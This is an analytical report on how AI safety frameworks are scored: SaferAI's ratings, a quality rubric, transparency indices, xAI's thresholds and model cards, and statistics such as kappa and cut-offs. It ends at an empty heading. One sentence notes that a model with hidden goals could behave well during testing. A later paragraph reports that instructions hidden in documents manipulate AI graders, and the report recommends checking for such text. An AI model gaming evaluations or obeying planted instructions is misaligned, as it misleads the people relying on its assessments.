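Stelling and colleagues say that SaferAI's ratings assess whether a framework contains commitments, not whether those commitments are good. The ratings use a graded scale, which looks better suited to judging quality because its upper levels use words like "robust" and "exemplary". But in their examples, a company could score well for defining thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous capability before release, or for promising outside audits by people who lack the expertise or independence to do them properly. They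 say a scorer would need internal documents and data on how well the measures perform to detect either problem.

The reason is partly that the level descriptions reward detail, so a longer and more specific passage tends to earn a higher level.

Suppose two hypothetical companies have policies on biological weapons. Company A names its virology test, says how often it will run it, explains the scoring, and promises extra safeguards once a model scores 95%. Company B says only that it will add safeguards before releasing any model that matches an average expert. Expert virologists average about 22% on one such test, so Company A's model could far outperform them without triggering the extra safeguards. Company A would still probably get the higher maturity level, because Company B doesn't say how it will measure an expert's performance or which safeguards it will add.

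So far, the problem with thresholds is mostly hypothetical. No company scored above 33% on SaferAI's group of criteria for risk thresholds, and xAI got only 10% for stating its thresholds in numbers, so its lenient figure for MASK added few points. The problem is more pressing for external audits because G42 scored 90% and Anthropic 75%. Under SaferAI's checklist, auditors should ideally be fully independent and have enough access. A company can promise both in its framework, but the text won't show whom it hired or what the auditors were allowed to see.

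Four of SaferAI's criteria come close to judging quality. They require a company to show that its thresholds keep risk within its tolerance, or that its safeguards are sufficient. Together they make up about 8% of the total score, and no company got more than 50% on any of them. These scores are probably the best place in the ratings to look for evidence that a framework would work.

Detail is still worth rewarding. Critics could attack xAI's 50% threshold only because xAI had published a number. A vague claim can also hide a weak measure, and SaferAI's scale is good at exposing that. xAI states in its August 2025 framework that its security is good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but it barely describes the measures, and SaferAI gave it 0% on the corresponding criterion.

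A low score is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. Stelling and colleagues argue that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. The company might do more in private, but the document gives outsiders no reason to think so. A high score shows that the company has written a thorough plan, but the plan could still be wrong.

Ratings that count other evidence can also rank companies differently. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments.

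### A rubric that grades quality directly

Alaga and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, designed their rubric to judge whether a framework is good enough for the risks it addresses. Its seven criteria fall into three categories, which correspond roughly to the three outcomes in the Seoul text. Its 21 indicators are questions to guide the grader and don't normally get their own scores.

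| Category | Criterion | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | A clear explanation of how the framework would keep risk acceptable; empirical evidence; expert agreement |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins; overlapping methods; stress tests; regular revision |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; the company's competence; its resources |
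| Adherence | Compliance | Clear responsibility; incentives for staff; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Staff access to resources; their autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; reasons for the commitments |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review of the framework; audits of how the company carries it out |

The adherence criteria concern how likely the company is to follow its framework, so a grader can apply them before anything has gone wrong. The assurance criteria concern whether outsiders can verify that the other criteria are met.

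Each criterion gets a grade from A to F, including E. The grade depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort is in proportion to the stakes. An A means further improvements would be marginal and the effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses, and the effort falls just short of what the stakes require. An F means almost every part needs work.

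The standard doesn't depend on what other companies do. Alaga and colleagues point out that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. If so, a company could follow every current best practice and still get a poor grade for credibility.

xAI's MASK threshold shows what grading credibility involves. The grader has to ask how a low rate of lying on this test would prevent people from losing control of a model. One MASK question casts the model as a zoo's marketing assistant and has a customer ask whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test then compares the answer with what the model says when someone asks neutrally. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post from AI Lab Watch, the author argues that this measures a model's willingness to lie when its instructions encourage it, which has little to do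 with whether it would pursue goals of its own. A model with hidden goals might also behave well on purpose while being tested.

The author adds that 50% is even more lenient than it sounds, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. An earlier xAI model, Grok 2, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%. These seem like good reasons to give the framework a low grade for credibility, whatever grade it deserves for clarity. Neither METR's table nor SaferAI's levels require a scorer to make this kind of argument.

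#### Who could do the grading

Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to apply the rubric:

- **Survey:** Independent experts, preferably more than 20, grade each criterion and give reasons. This is the cheapest method, but a fixed questionnaire leaves little room for discussion.
- **Delphi study:** Experts grade separately, see the group's grades and anonymous summaries of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can then change their grades. This takes more time, and participants may defer to prominent experts instead of the best arguments.
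- **Audit:** Auditors get confidential information, interview key staff and may watch or carry out safety tests. This costs the most and depends on the company's cooperation.

Graders need different kinds of access for different criteria. An outsider can grade transparency from a framework's published text, but can't learn much from it about whether the safety staff have enough money or can resist pressure from the product team. Alaga and colleagues think audits would be particularly useful for four of the seven criteria (credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment). Auditors would probably have to sign confidentiality agreements, though, so readers might see a grade without the evidence behind it.

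Grading credibility and robustness also requires knowledge of AI safety and governance that few people have. Alaga and colleagues concede that graders may disagree, especially about the middle grades, because the concepts are hard to measure. They also concede that the rubric doesn't tell a company how to improve. SaferAI's checklists are more useful for that.

They advise against a single overall grade, since a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness wouldn't deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else. If someone does want a total, they suggest multiplying the three categories:

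(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying the scores keeps good paperwork from making up for an ineffective plan. A framework with 10% for effectiveness and 90% for each of the other two criteria averages 63%, ahead of one with 50% for everything. If the weights are all 1, the products are 8% and 12.5%, so the order is reversed. But the weights in this formula don't work as intended, because they multiply every framework's total by the same amount and so can't change the ranking. To make effectiveness count for more, the formula would have to raise the effectiveness score to a higher power.

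Alaga and colleagues didn't grade any real frameworks with their rubric, and their sample table contains invented grades for five hypothetical ones. Stelling and colleagues list the rubric among criteria that researchers had proposed but not applied, and they used their own 65 criteria instead. They expect a framework that scores high on those criteria to also do well on a broader rubric like Alaga and colleagues'. That is plausible for transparency, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that they don't assess quality. Grading the same twelve frameworks both ways would show whether they are right.

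### When a company doesn't follow the document

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a much-cited case of a company failing to follow through. Nolan reported that xAI didn't answer questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI hadn't published the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

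On a strict reading, xAI probably didn't violate its draft framework. Stelling and colleagues write that xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but only the February draft existed at the time, and it said that xAI "may publish" such results (xAI, 2025). The draft was also meant for models "not currently in development", so it may not have covered Grok 4.

The Seoul text is a better basis for the criticism. Commitment VII, on transparency, covers risk assessment, and the text's list of best practices includes reporting a model's capabilities and limitations.

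SaferAI's ratings don't reflect xAI's release of Grok 4 without a full report. xAI got 25% for its promise to share evaluation results, and would have got the same if it had published one.

#### The model card and its results

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch and the same day as the final framework. The Transparency Index requires companies to publish risk evaluations at the time of release, so a card this late wouldn't earn that point.

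The card makes it possible to compare Grok 4 with the example thresholds in the February draft:

| Test | Example threshold in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory problems) | 15% | 60% |
| BioLP-bench (mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 47% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 87% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity knowledge) | 50% | 79% |
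| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | Under 50% | 43% |

Grok 4 stayed within the threshold only on MASK. MASK is also the only one of these six tests that xAI kept as a condition for deployment in the final framework.

That looks bad, but the draft's figures were placeholders that xAI had not yet adopted. The draft also didn't specify whether its thresholds applied with or without safeguards, and xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards before running the first five tests. xAI may have meant the limits for models with safeguards. GPT-4, an older model, had already scored 82% on WMDP-Bio, so a 65% limit on raw knowledge would have ruled out models well behind the best ones.

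In the final framework, xAI relies on safeguards for biological and chemical risks and requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. xAI reported in the card that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, on a broader set than the threshold uses. But according to the AI Lab Watch post, about a week later the model still gave instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, when asked directly. It later stopped doing so. A scorer who relied on the card alone would have recorded the safeguard as working.

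#### A clearer breach

The week after xAI published its framework, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. According to the AI Lab Watch post, its model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, above the framework's 50% limit. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be sensible reasons to worry less about the model, but the framework made no exception for either.

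A yes/no item works well here. If it asks whether every model the company released met its own threshold, the answer is no, and xAI's explanation can go in a note next to the 0. But scoring compliance alone would reward companies that promise nothing definite. Outsiders could identify xAI's breach because it had published both a numerical limit and the result. A company that promised only "appropriate" honesty could have released the same model without a recorded breach.

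The answer is also weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Grok 4 met the threshold and Grok Code Fast 1 didn't, but if the critics are right about MASK, neither result shows whether the model was safe. A scorer should therefore publish a judgement of the threshold's quality alongside the record of compliance.

#### Later releases

xAI has published cards for later models, including xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April. It has also revised its framework. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year.

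Nine days later the company, now also called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 without a model card, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, five days after the launch. It includes safety results, but xAI says its main purpose is to detail the model's capabilities.

A scorer who asked once a year whether xAI publishes model cards could have answered yes in both 2025 and 2026. Recording each model's launch date and card date would show that the card came six weeks after launch for Grok 4 and five days after launch for Grok 4.5.

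## How far scorers agree, and how much detail each format keeps

Yes/no questions often leave out detail, such as how late a model card came out, so that scorers agree more. Published agreement figures and some arithmetic give a rough idea of the size of this tradeoff.

### Agreement beyond chance

The agreement rate is the share of items to which two scorers, working separately, gave the same score. It flatters yes/no scoring, because two people who answer at random will still agree half the time if yes and no are equally likely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

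kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In the 2023 transparency index, the scorers agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores, and companies earned 37% of the points on average. Two scorers who each said yes at random 37% of the time would both say yes on 14% of the items (0.37 × 0.37) and both say no on 40% (0.63 × 0.63), so chance agreement is about 53%. That gives a kappa of 0.68, close to the 0.67 that Bommasani and colleagues published. This estimate assumes that both scorers said yes at the same rate and that this rate matched the average score.

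*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported 206 disagreements, and Wan and colleagues reported 138 in the 2025 edition. The table uses the same shortcut for both editions and for the study of the White House commitments.

| Scorecard | Decisions | Disagreements | Agreement rate | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.68 (published: 0.67) |
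| Transparency index, 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 0.70 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.75 |
| White House commitments | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | 0.51 |

The 2025 estimate uses an average score of 31% because the scorers worked before the companies' replies raised the average to 41%. With 41%, the estimate would be 0.78.

Under a common guideline from the statisticians Landis and Koch, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and one between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". All three editions of the index reach the substantial band. Wang and colleagues also describe their 75.6% agreement as substantial, but its estimated kappa of 0.51 is only moderate. Their scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions and would have had to agree on about 387 to reach the substantial band. The equal-rates assumption makes little difference, because kappa would be about 0.54 even if the same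 scorer had said yes in all 117 disagreements.

The study's two scorers disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators per company. That could move a company's total by up to 24 percentage points if every disagreement went the same way, though some would normally cancel out. Discussion probably made the published scores more reliable than either scorer's own, but a different team might have settled the disagreements differently. The 2024 edition of the index raises the possibility of using scorers from outside the research team in future, which would test reliability better.

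All four scorecards in the table use yes/no questions, so the format can't explain why agreement ranges from 76% to 89%. Wang and colleagues blame the commitments' ambiguous wording and the uneven detail in companies' documents. The index's history suggests that wording matters more than detail. In 2024, companies began submitting reports that addressed each indicator directly, which the team expected to make scoring less subjective, but agreement hardly changed. It rose in 2025, after the team rewrote most of the indicators and added examples. The mix of companies had also changed by then, so the new wording may not explain the whole increase.

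Kappa can also be misleading when nearly every answer is the same. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a 2025 paper on AI-written research plans, three AI models agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a plan was free of ethical problems. Kappa was still below 0.25, because almost all the plans were fine, which made chance agreement very high. An indicator for whether a company publishes its terms of use would have the same problem, since all 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index had done so. A scorecard should publish both kappa and the percentage of agreement.

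### Near misses on a graded scale

Stelling and colleagues give no agreement rate for SaferAI's ratings. Their reviewers checked scores that a colleague had already assigned, so a rate based on those checks would be weak evidence of how often two people scoring separately would agree. A reviewer who sees a score of 25% with a written reason may accept it even if they would have chosen 50% themselves.

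Ordinary kappa would also be a harsh test of SaferAI's scale, because it treats a disagreement between 25% and 50% as being just as bad as one between 0% and 100%. Weighted kappa penalises near misses less:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A gap of three levels counts three times as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and nine times as much with quadratic weights.

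In *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they are in use, two raters placed seven governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, so the same ratings can count as moderate or substantial agreement depending on the weights. The raters' instructions had specified quadratic weights in advance, so the weights weren't chosen because they gave the best result. But with only seven items, exact agreement on one more would have raised the quadratic figure to 0.87.

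SaferAI's levels are unevenly spaced. The gaps from 0% to 10% and from 25% to 50% are each one level, but the second changes a company's score by two and a half times as much. Weights based on percentage points would reflect this difference, unlike weights based on the number of levels.

Some researchers go further and count a one-step difference as full agreement. *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), a test of AI health advice, applied this rule to five experts' rankings and reported kappas of 0.65 to 0.81 between pairs of experts across all tasks. On SaferAI's scale, the same rule would hide disagreements between scores of 25% and 50%, where the boundary is unclear.

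Weighting disagreements by size makes no difference to yes/no scores, because every disagreement is the same size. Two scorers who judge a policy almost the same still end up a full point apart if one puts it just above the cut-off and the other just below.

### What a cut-off discards

Suppose that companies' true quality on some practice ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and that a company gets a yes if its quality is above a cut-off t. The covariance between quality and the answer is t(1−t)/2. The variance of quality is 1/12, and the variance of the answer is t(1−t). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the two variances multiplied together gives the correlation:

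correlation = √(3t(1−t))

| Cut-off | Companies that get a yes | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.38 |

A high cut-off loses as much detail as the corresponding low one, so 0.9 also gives 0.52. If quality follows a bell curve instead, even a cut at the median gives only 0.80, because many companies near the middle are almost equally good but fall on opposite sides of the cut.

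This loss also makes it harder to study whether safety practices work. If quality scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the median into two groups means a researcher would need about 1.6 times as many companies to detect a weak link between quality and an outcome such as the number of safety incidents. SaferAI found only twelve companies with a framework to grade.

A badly placed yes/no cut-off can hide the differences between companies. In SaferAI's results, the twelve companies' scores in the four dimensions all lie between 5% and 49%. A cut-off at 50% would turn all 48 scores into 0, and a cut-off just above zero would turn them all into 1. Either way, Anthropic's 49% for risk governance would look the same as Cohere's 7%.

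A yes/no cut-off at 20% would split the companies six and six on governance, and the answers would correlate with the graded scores at 0.78. But Amazon (21%) would get the same yes as Anthropic, while Naver (18%) would get a no. A cut-off at 30% would raise the correlation to 0.88, because Anthropic, G42 and OpenAI score well above the other companies. However, a scorer would have to see the grades to know that, and should choose the cut-off before scoring anyone.

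Using SaferAI's grades as the truth in these correlations favours the graded format. The example is also harsher than a real yes/no index, which would apply a cut-off to each criterion rather than to a whole dimension.

Adding levels recovers much of the lost detail. If quality is spread evenly and the scale has m equal levels, the correlation between score and quality is √(1−1/m²). That is 0.87 for two levels, 0.94 for three, 0.98 for five and 0.99 for seven. Adding a third level takes only one more yes/no question and recovers more than half of the loss.

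### How many levels scorers can use

Extra levels help only if scorers can tell them apart. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which GPT-4 scored answers out of 10. When compared with human scores, its ratings fell into only three groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. The paper therefore uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2. By the formula above, this loses little compared with a longer scale.

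Research on human scorers is mixed on whether finer scales reduce agreement. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal work, reports that finer sets of labels lower agreement. But *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people rated computer-generated text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or yes/no ones.

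Both can be true, because scorers are usually less likely to match exactly when they have more options. Suppose that two scorers rate a policy's quality out of 100, and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Quality is again spread evenly. The table compares a yes/no question that has a cut-off at 50 with a scale of seven equal levels.

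| Measure | Yes/no | Seven levels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 89% | 45% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Correlation with true quality | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The scorers are equally accurate in both columns. They give the same answer about half as often on the seven-level scale as with yes/no scoring, but their seven-level scores follow true quality more closely. A higher agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that yes/no scoring is better, unless asking a yes/no question makes the scorers more accurate.

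Scorers may well agree more on yes/no questions, since checking whether a company disclosed its hardware is easier than judging how thoroughly it manages risk. But even a yes/no question that everyone answered perfectly would correlate with quality at only 0.87 in this example. The seven-level scale would do better than that unless its scoring errors reached about 17 points. SaferAI's scoring errors could be above or below that level, and only separate scores from a second person would show which.

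Scorers could also compare policies in pairs instead of assigning levels. In JudgmentBench, a test that the legal review describes, practising lawyers graded answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers recovered the order of quality almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely recovered it when they scored answers with a rubric. However, the researchers had made each answer better or worse in every respect, which makes comparison unusually easy. Safety frameworks differ in what they cover, so one may be better on security and the other on governance.

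Pairwise comparison would also take much longer. Twelve companies make 66 pairs, so SaferAI's 65 criteria would require 4,290 comparisons instead of 780 scores. It would produce a ranking, which wouldn't show that even the best framework falls far short of the standard.

### Language models as scorers

AI models could do much of the scoring cheaply, and several recent tests compare their scores with people's. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as scorers of long research reports. It used macro F1, which weights each possible answer equally and has a maximum of 1, to measure how well the models matched human scorers. Their macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 when the only answers were yes and no, but 0.53 to 0.57 when "partial" was also allowed.

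Part of that drop would occur even with random guessing, which would score about 0.50 with two equally common answers and 0.33 with three. After allowing for this, the models still did worse with three options, but the gap is smaller. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good work from bad. The F1 figures are better evidence for the added ambiguity than for the lack of benefit, because they don't measure how much detail the middle answer preserves.

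Splitting a graded scale into small yes/no questions also seems to help raters agree. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, reports that agreement improved significantly when a team led by Mallinar did this. Each question needs careful wording, and leaving that to a language model is risky. According to the legal review, agreement fell when models expanded rubrics that people had written.

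Li and colleagues compared only graded scales. Twelve graduate students and six AI models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100, where 1 means identical scores. These results only weakly support using six levels, because raters could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5.

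Agreement depended much more on the task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.91 for judging how similar two sentences were, but 0.52 for judging answers to open-ended questions. Grading a safety framework is closer to judging open-ended answers. The models in this test, such as GPT-4o, are now out of date, and newer ones may do better on both tasks.

Individual scores can also be unreliable even when the average is accurate. *BenGER* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's grades for solutions to German legal problems with those of people who didn't know who or what had written each solution. The model's average grade was within 0.01 points of the human average, but its grades for individual solutions were off by an average of 10.8 points. Similar errors in a company scorecard could put companies in the wrong order while barely changing the industry average.

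In the same test, the model's points correlated with the human reviewers' average at 0.76, and its pass/fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60. The two figures are on different scales, so they don't show which format suited the model better. Agreement was highest on structured criteria and lowest on presentation and form, which again suggests that clear criteria matter at least as much as the number of levels.

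Companies would have a reason to tailor their safety frameworks to an AI scorer. The legal review reports that instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attacks on average. A company could hide similar instructions in its safety framework, in text that a human reader would skip or never see. Anyone using an AI scorer should at least check the document for such text and have a person read the passages behind any high score.

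Results can also change with the model or the wording of the prompt. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem among policy analysts who use commercial models to score AI legislation, and adds that the models' built-in value judgements are rarely visible. Using one model and one prompt for every company would make the scores more consistent, but it could also repeat the same mistake for all twelve. Two runs of the same model may agree almost perfectly because they make the same mistakes, so their kappa would be weak evidence that the scores are right.

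## Totals, rankings and changes over time

Even when scorers agree on every item, the method for combining item scores into a total can determine which company ranks first. If the items change between editions, a company can also seem to improve or decline when it has done nothing differently.

### Adding up yes/no answers

An unweighted sum treats every item as equally important. In the 2025 transparency index, a company gets one point for publishing its terms of use and another for testing its model's risks before release and publishing the results when the model is released. All 13 companies got the first point and four got the second. Few people would say the two matter equally, but a scorer who chose other weights would have to defend them.

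The weights affect the ranking of two companies less when one discloses nearly everything that the other does. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI got only two points that Anthropic didn't, for its AI bug bounty and its policy on deleting user data. Anthropic got 13 that OpenAI didn't, so it ranks higher unless those two points weigh more than the 13 combined.

Google (41 points) and Amazon (39) are much closer. Google got ten points that Amazon didn't, and Amazon got eight that Google didn't. A reader who gave each of Amazon's eight items 30% more weight than each of Google's ten would rank Amazon first.

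Grouping items by subject can also change companies' ranking. The index's 15 largest subjects contain 89 of the 100 indicators, and Google and Amazon each get 35 points on them. If the 15 subjects count equally, Amazon averages 42% and Google 40%. Amazon scores higher on risks and safeguards, which have five indicators each, and Google scores higher on data acquisition, which has 12.

### Averaging levels

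Averaging graded scores also assumes that the distances between levels are real. Suppose Company A gets 25% on three equally weighted criteria, while Company B gets 0%, 0% and 90%. Company B ranks higher, averaging 30% to Company A's 25%. If SaferAI's seven levels were numbered from 0 to 6 instead of given percentages, 25% would become 2 and 90% would become 5. Company A would then rank higher, averaging 2 to Company B's 1.67.

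| Method | Company A | Company B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the percentages | 25 | 30 | B |
| Average of the level numbers | 2 | 1.67 | A |
| Median of the percentages | 25 | 0 | A |

The two averages disagree because 90% is 3.6 times 25%, while level 5 is only 2.5 times level 2. The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the levels. But most of SaferAI's scores are low, so medians would probably leave many companies tied.

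In a milder case from SaferAI's actual scores, OpenAI got 0% for having an executive risk officer and 90% for its advisory committee, while Anthropic got 75% and 10%. If the two criteria count equally, OpenAI leads by 45% to 42.5% when the percentages are averaged, but the companies tie when the level numbers are averaged instead.

The spacing of the levels has a limited effect on the overall scores. Equally spaced levels would be worth 0%, 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% and 100%, so no single score or total would change by more than about eight points. Anthropic, which leads Cohere by 26 points, would still be ahead, but the order of the six companies between 16% and 21% might change.

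Stelling and colleagues have a good reason to include a 10% level, which is to distinguish absence from minimal presence, but this doesn't show that moving from 25% to 50% improves safety more than moving from 0% to 10%. Scorecard makers who average levels should test whether their ranking would hold if the levels were spaced in another reasonable way.

### Why scorecards rank the same companies differently

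SaferAI put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Much of this difference comes from scope. SaferAI assessed only the companies' written frameworks, and Meta's is relatively strong. It sets out concrete threat scenarios, which helped Meta get the highest score for risk modelling (41%), and makes fairly detailed promises about monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch also counts other work, including safety research and model cards, where a well-written framework doesn't raise a company's score.

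In the Future of Life Institute's report card, a company's grade can depend on how many domains are counted. For the domain on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence but had its own panel assign the grades. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Across all six domains, which include tests of the models and records of harm, Google DeepMind also got a C, but Meta got a D+.

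The panel put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta on frameworks, while SaferAI had put Meta ahead. Scope doesn't explain the difference, but the panel saw newer evidence, and each expert chose their own weights. Different weights alone could reverse Meta's one-point lead. Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind on three of SaferAI's dimensions but lower on risk treatment, with 20% against 27%. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead.

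To isolate the effect of format, a scorer has to keep the evidence the same. The table turns SaferAI's four dimension scores for each company into yes/no answers, using different cut-offs:

| Least score that earns a yes | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 3 | 3 |
| 21% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 |

Meta can finish ahead, level or behind depending on the cut-off, even though the documents and the scorers' judgements stay the same. A real yes/no index would have many more items, so each cut-off would matter less. Still, a one-point difference between two companies is too small to show which has the better framework.

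### The transparency index's fall

The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a deterioration in transparency, but they had also changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 used in 2025, nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new.

The team made several questions stricter and relaxed others. Companies now have to list only their five largest sources of each type of data instead of every source. A company can also get a point by explaining that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the business that does. Nobody has measured the net effect of the changes on scores.

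The mix of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which the index scored for the first time, averaged about 24 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 46, so they account for roughly five points of the 17-point fall.

The companies themselves also provided less evidence. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports, but only seven did in 2025. Mistral, which was not among the seven, fell by 37 points, and some of that may be due to the missing report. But Meta submitted a report in both years and still fell by 29 points. OpenAI (down 14), Google (down 6) and Amazon (down 2) also submitted reports in both years.

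The best evidence that companies became less open comes from individual disclosures, which can be compared across years even if the scoring questions change. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it published none of these figures.

The nine unchanged indicators are too few to measure a trend, since a single changed answer would change a company's score on them by 11 percentage points. It would be better to score the 2025 evidence with the 2024 questions as well. This would require up to 1,300 extra decisions for 13 companies, but it would show how much of the fall comes from the new questions.

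The rise from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret because the team kept all 100 indicators. But the team also changed the rules of evidence by letting companies publish new information in their reports, which companies did for 16.6 indicators on average. The public learned more, partly because the team had started asking companies directly.

The Future of Life Institute keeps its questions more stable, carrying over 35 of the 37 indicators in its summer 2026 edition from the previous one. Companies' ranks are still hard to compare between editions. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but this was the first time it didn't return the survey, and both new indicators are in the current harms domain, where it got an F. Judging by the published grades, xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba, which ranked fifth and sixth, if that domain didn't count.

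Letter grades can also exaggerate a small change. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, 0.02 points below the C+ boundary, though one passage in the institute's report still lists it as a C+. The panel graded on a scale, but converting the scores to letters reintroduces the sharp cut-offs of yes/no scoring.

### SaferAI's change of scale

Anthropic scored 2.2 on SaferAI's 2024 scale of 0 to 5, or 44% of the maximum. Its later score of 34% measures something different, so the ten-point difference does not show a decline.

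The later ratings exclude research papers and model documentation, so a company that described a good practice only in those sources could lose credit while still following it.

SaferAI also added risk governance, on which Anthropic scored 49%, its highest score. Without governance, Anthropic's later score would be about 29%, and the apparent fall would be 15 points instead of ten. The criteria and level descriptions also changed, and the two scales can't be reliably converted into each other.

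xAI went the other way, from 0 to 16%. It had published a framework in between, so it clearly disclosed more, but the 16 points don't measure how much it improved. SaferAI now plans to keep its method fixed, which should make later changes much easier to read.

### Policies that weaken without disappearing

Even when its questions stay the same, a yes/no index can miss that a company has weakened a policy without withdrawing it. Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 while Stelling and colleagues were scoring it. They found several passages that were weaker in the new version and lowered the scores for the affected criteria.

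Three of these changes are listed below, each with a loose and a strict yes/no question. The two digits are the answers for the old and new versions.

| Change from version 2.0 to 3.0 | Loose question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold for AI speeding up AI research no longer gives an example of twice the 2020–2024 pace | Is there a threshold? 1, 1 | Does it include a number? 1, 0 |
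| Safety cases "may" be updated instead of "will" | Does the framework mention updates? 1, 1 | Does it promise them? 1, 0 |
| An "appropriate governance function" replaces three named councils | Does some body have oversight? 1, 1 | Does the framework name it? 1, 0 |

The strict questions catch all three changes, and the loose ones catch none. A yes/no question detects a weaker policy only if the policy falls below the cut-off, so the scorer has to guess in advance where a policy might weaken. A graded scale doesn't require that guess, but it detects a change only if the new wording is weak enough to put the policy on a lower level, and the middle levels are far apart.

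An overall score can also hide a weaker promise. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company. Those additions could earn as many points as the framework loses for its weaker passages. A reader who saw only the total might think nothing had changed, when the framework covered more risks but committed the company less firmly on some of them.

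Sometimes a revision is justified. An old threshold may have been badly chosen, or a company may have strengthened its internal process while shortening its public description. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't easily tell such cases from a retreat unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them.

### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

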